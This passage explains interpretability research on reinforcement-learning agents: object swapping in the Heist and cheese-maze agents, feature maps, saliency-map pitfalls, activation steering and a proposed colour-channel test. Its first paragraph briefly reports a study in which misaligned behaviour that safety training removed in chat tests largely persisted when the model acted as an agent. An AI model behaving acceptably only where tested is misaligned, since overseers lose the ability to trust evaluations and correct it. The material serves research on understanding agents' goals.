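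Results from short conversations may not hold for these agents either. Dubiński and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), although they did not test reinforcement learning themselves. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated a model's misaligned behaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model was tested as an agent. A graded series for such a model would have to vary both the wording of the prompt and the setting, from a chat to a task with tools.

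## Measuring the response inside the network

A preference test requires the agent to walk, so its result depends on the maze layout and accidental contacts as well as on the objects. Researchers can measure the response more directly by taking one image of a maze, changing only the object in it, and recording the network's response to each version.

Researchers can measure the response in three sets of numbers. The *activations* are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The *value estimate* is the network's prediction of the reward still to come, which PPO uses in training. The *action probabilities* determine the agent's next move. An agent without memory produces the same numbers every time it receives the same image, so if two images differ only in the object, any difference in the numbers must come from the object.

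It is safest to record both the value estimate and the action probabilities, because they can reflect different goals. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor, which chooses moves, and the critic, which estimates value, learned different proxy goals. A red line might therefore raise an agent's value estimate without making the agent more likely to approach it.

### Four objects in Heist

A master's student at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, used object swapping in Heist, another Procgen game. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises the thesis.

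The network processes images with layers of learned filters, and each filter produces a grid of activations that covers the whole image. Researchers call this grid a *feature map* or a channel, though it is different from the image's red, green and blue colour channels.

The student built a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. The agent walked through it once, and at every step the student captured four versions of the image, one with each key and one with the gem. Largely the same feature maps responded to all four objects, but at different strengths. As the agent walked, the average activations for different objects rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the later layer conv4a.

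These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared response than they look, because all four versions contain the same walls and the same agent in the same place, which also affect the activations. Suppose a map's average activation over four steps is 2, 4, 6 and 8 with no object. One object adds 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and another adds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The first object's effect shrinks as the second's grows, yet the totals correlate perfectly. Subtracting the activations for the same maze with no object would remove the shared part.

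The differences in strength are more informative, but they do not show a response graded by shared features, because the agent had learned to collect all four objects and none was a partial match for a single trained goal. The student attributes the differences to the stage of the game. Strongly negative activations mark the places the agent still has to visit, and they move towards zero as it collects the objects there. In one map, the mean rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode.

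The sharing also depends on the layer. In the first layer, with over 90% accuracy, five maps could each identify the blue key, five could each identify the red key, and three could each identify the gem. A researcher who examined only that layer would have concluded that the network has a separate detector for most of the objects.

### Units that track the cheese

The Heist work builds on an earlier study of a maze agent with one goal, a piece of cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the top right-hand 5 × 5 cells. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right-hand corner. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 feature maps of 16 × 16 activations each. By looking at these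 maps, Mini and colleagues found 11 whose activations followed the position of the cheese.

To test whether the agent uses these 11 maps, the researchers replaced the maps' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. They then checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the junction where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese had been in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it had been in the same place. The maps therefore carry information about where the cheese is, and the agent acts on it. The changes that occurred when the cheese was in the same place suggest that the maps also carry some other information.

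Mini and colleagues also tested an object swap in which the cheese is replaced with nothing, subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Removing this difference from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and in most of the mazes they show, it behaved as if the cheese were invisible. Adding the difference a second time had no effect on cheese-seeking. A larger activation therefore does not always produce stronger pursuit, which limits the use of activation size as a measure of pursuit.

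The Cape Town student contrasts these dedicated cheese maps with the shared maps in Heist, and suggests that networks represent one goal differently from several. The contrast may be weaker than it seems, because a map that responds to any object will look like a cheese map if cheese is the only object in the maze. In their tests, Mini and colleagues moved or removed the cheese but did not change its colour or shape. Putting a key or a gem in the same cell would show whether the 11 maps are specific to cheese. The two networks also differ in size, with 15 convolutional layers in the maze agent and five in the Heist agent.

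### The trouble with saliency maps

A more common way to look inside an agent is a saliency map, a heat map that shows how much each part of the image affects the network's output. Some methods blur or mask a small region and measure the change in output, and others calculate the effect from the network's weights. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied saliency methods to a maze agent. *Understanding RL Vision* describes a related method that traces a CoinRun agent's value estimate back to the objects on the screen.

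Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 46 claims about agents' behaviour that other researchers had based on saliency maps, and found that only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three such claims of their own by changing the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, saliency maps highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, as if the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened for moves in one direction and strengthened for moves in the other, although the gap was still there. In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Resetting or randomising the score harmed the agent's play but hardly changed the highlighting.

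A saliency map that highlighted a red line as strongly as a white one would be poor evidence that an agent treats both as goals. Many saliency methods measure only the size of a change in output, so the red line would also stand out if the agent were avoiding it.

Atrey and colleagues recommend testing such claims by changing the state of the game rather than blurring pixels, which produces images that the game would never draw. Swapping an object through the game's software follows this recommendation. Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the researcher intended. Changing a white line to red is one, because it lowers total brightness as well as channel overlap, so the brightness controls are still necessary.

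### What a graded activation would prove

Suppose a feature map's activation is 3 for a white line, 2 for a yellow line, 1 for a red line and 0 for an empty cell. This graded response looks like feature matching. But if the next layer passes on a signal only when the activation exceeds 2.5, the agent will pursue white lines and ignore the rest. It will behave as if it required an exact colour match, even though the activations in the feature map are graded.

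Some graded signals are unavoidable. Before any thresholds apply, a filter in the first layer computes

a = b + w_R R + w_G G + w_B B

at each pixel it covers, where R, G and B are the colour values, the w's are its weights and b is a constant. On a black background, its response to a white line is therefore exactly the sum of its responses to a red, a green and a blue line of the same shape, once b is subtracted from each. This holds for every network of this kind, including an untrained one and an exact matcher. Additive responses near the input are evidence about arithmetic and not about learning. The informative question is how far through the network they survive, so a researcher should take the same reading at every layer. The layer where a slope turns into a step is the likely place where the network starts to require a combination.

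A signal can also be present without influencing the agent's choices. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to find goals in an agent that plays the survival game Craftax. Probes trained to read goal information from the agent's activations were little help in redirecting it.

*Steering* directly tests whether activations influence behaviour, by editing them and observing what the agent does. Mini and colleagues could often send the agent to a particular part of the maze by setting the corresponding activation, one of 32,768, to a large positive value. In Heist, the student placed the four objects in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. Without steering, the agent collected the blue key first 93% of the time. When 4.8 was added to every activation in conv4a, it collected the green key first 94% of the time.

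These edits show that the network can turn a certain pattern into a certain move, but it may never produce that pattern by itself. When the Heist student edited single maps at one location, most successful edits needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of the map's normal activations. The effects of uniform offsets were also hard to predict. Subtracting 5.8 in conv4a favoured the red key, but so did adding 0.3 in an earlier layer, conv2a. If activation strength simply encoded which object to pursue, the direction should at least be consistent within a layer. The student is unsure why negative offsets in conv4a lead to the red key.

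Setting activations to zero gives better evidence, because zero is a normal value for them. When the student did this in three arms of the cross, the agent always went to the remaining arm, whichever objects the zeroed arms contained. The signal therefore seems to mark whether a place is worth visiting more than which object is there. Normal values can still form an abnormal combination. Mini and colleagues combined 11 maps from one maze with 117 from another, which changed 11% of moves, and some of those changes may have come from the mismatch between the maps.

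### Running the colour series on released agents

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that swaps lines with one, two and three lit colour channels and measures the network's response. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes the nearest idea, a plan to train an agent on red and blue keys and then edit its network, without retraining, so that it collects purple keys. Purple lights both the red and blue channels, so the plan concerns how a network combines partial matches, but it starts by editing the network rather than measuring its response.

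The experiment needs no new training, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek released their models. Take one of the 512 agents trained on a white line. Place it at a junction in a maze with a single line, where one move is the start of the shortest route to the line and another leads away. Then draw the same maze eight times with the line in each of the pure colours. The black line is invisible, so it serves as the empty maze. For each image, record the activations where the line is, the value estimate, and the log-odds of the two moves:

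L = ln(p_towards / p_away)

Log-odds are more useful than probabilities here because they don't compress strong preferences near 100%. The response to a colour is r(colour) = L(colour) − L(black). Subtracting L(black) removes any tendency to make that move regardless of the line. With 1,000 mazes per agent, the whole experiment needs about 4.1 million images, far fewer than the original behavioural tests.

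The eight colours include every combination of lit channels, so two simple sums can detect whether an agent needs particular channels together:

pair term (red and green) = r(yellow) − r(red) − r(green)

three-way term = r(white) − r(yellow) − r(purple) − r(cyan) + r(red) + r(green) + r(blue)

If the response to white is scaled to 1, different rules predict these results:

| Rule | r(red) | r(green) | r(blue) | Pair term, red and green | Three-way term |
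|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up channels equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses green alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs red and green together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts any lit channel | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Each agent has its own row of results, which avoids averaging across agents, but the researcher should still look at each maze separately. Pearce's configural account predicts the same numbers as the first row, because these tests only remove features.

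The next step is to find out which activations matter by running the network on the maze with the red line, but replacing the activations around the line in one layer with those from the white-line image. If the log-odds rise to the level for white, that layer carries the difference between the two colours in a form that the agent uses. Mini and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the cheese maps. The risk of abnormal combinations of activations is smaller here because the two images are identical except for the line.

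Some agents trained on a red line unexpectedly chose a red gem over a yellow line, and a few images are enough to test why. The images show a red line and then a yellow line in the same cell, with no gem in the maze. If the response to yellow is weaker than to red in the agents that chose the gem, and about the same in the agents that chose the yellow line, then the green added to red to make yellow deterred the first group. If both groups respond equally to the two lines, the explanation must involve the gem or the presence of two objects at once.
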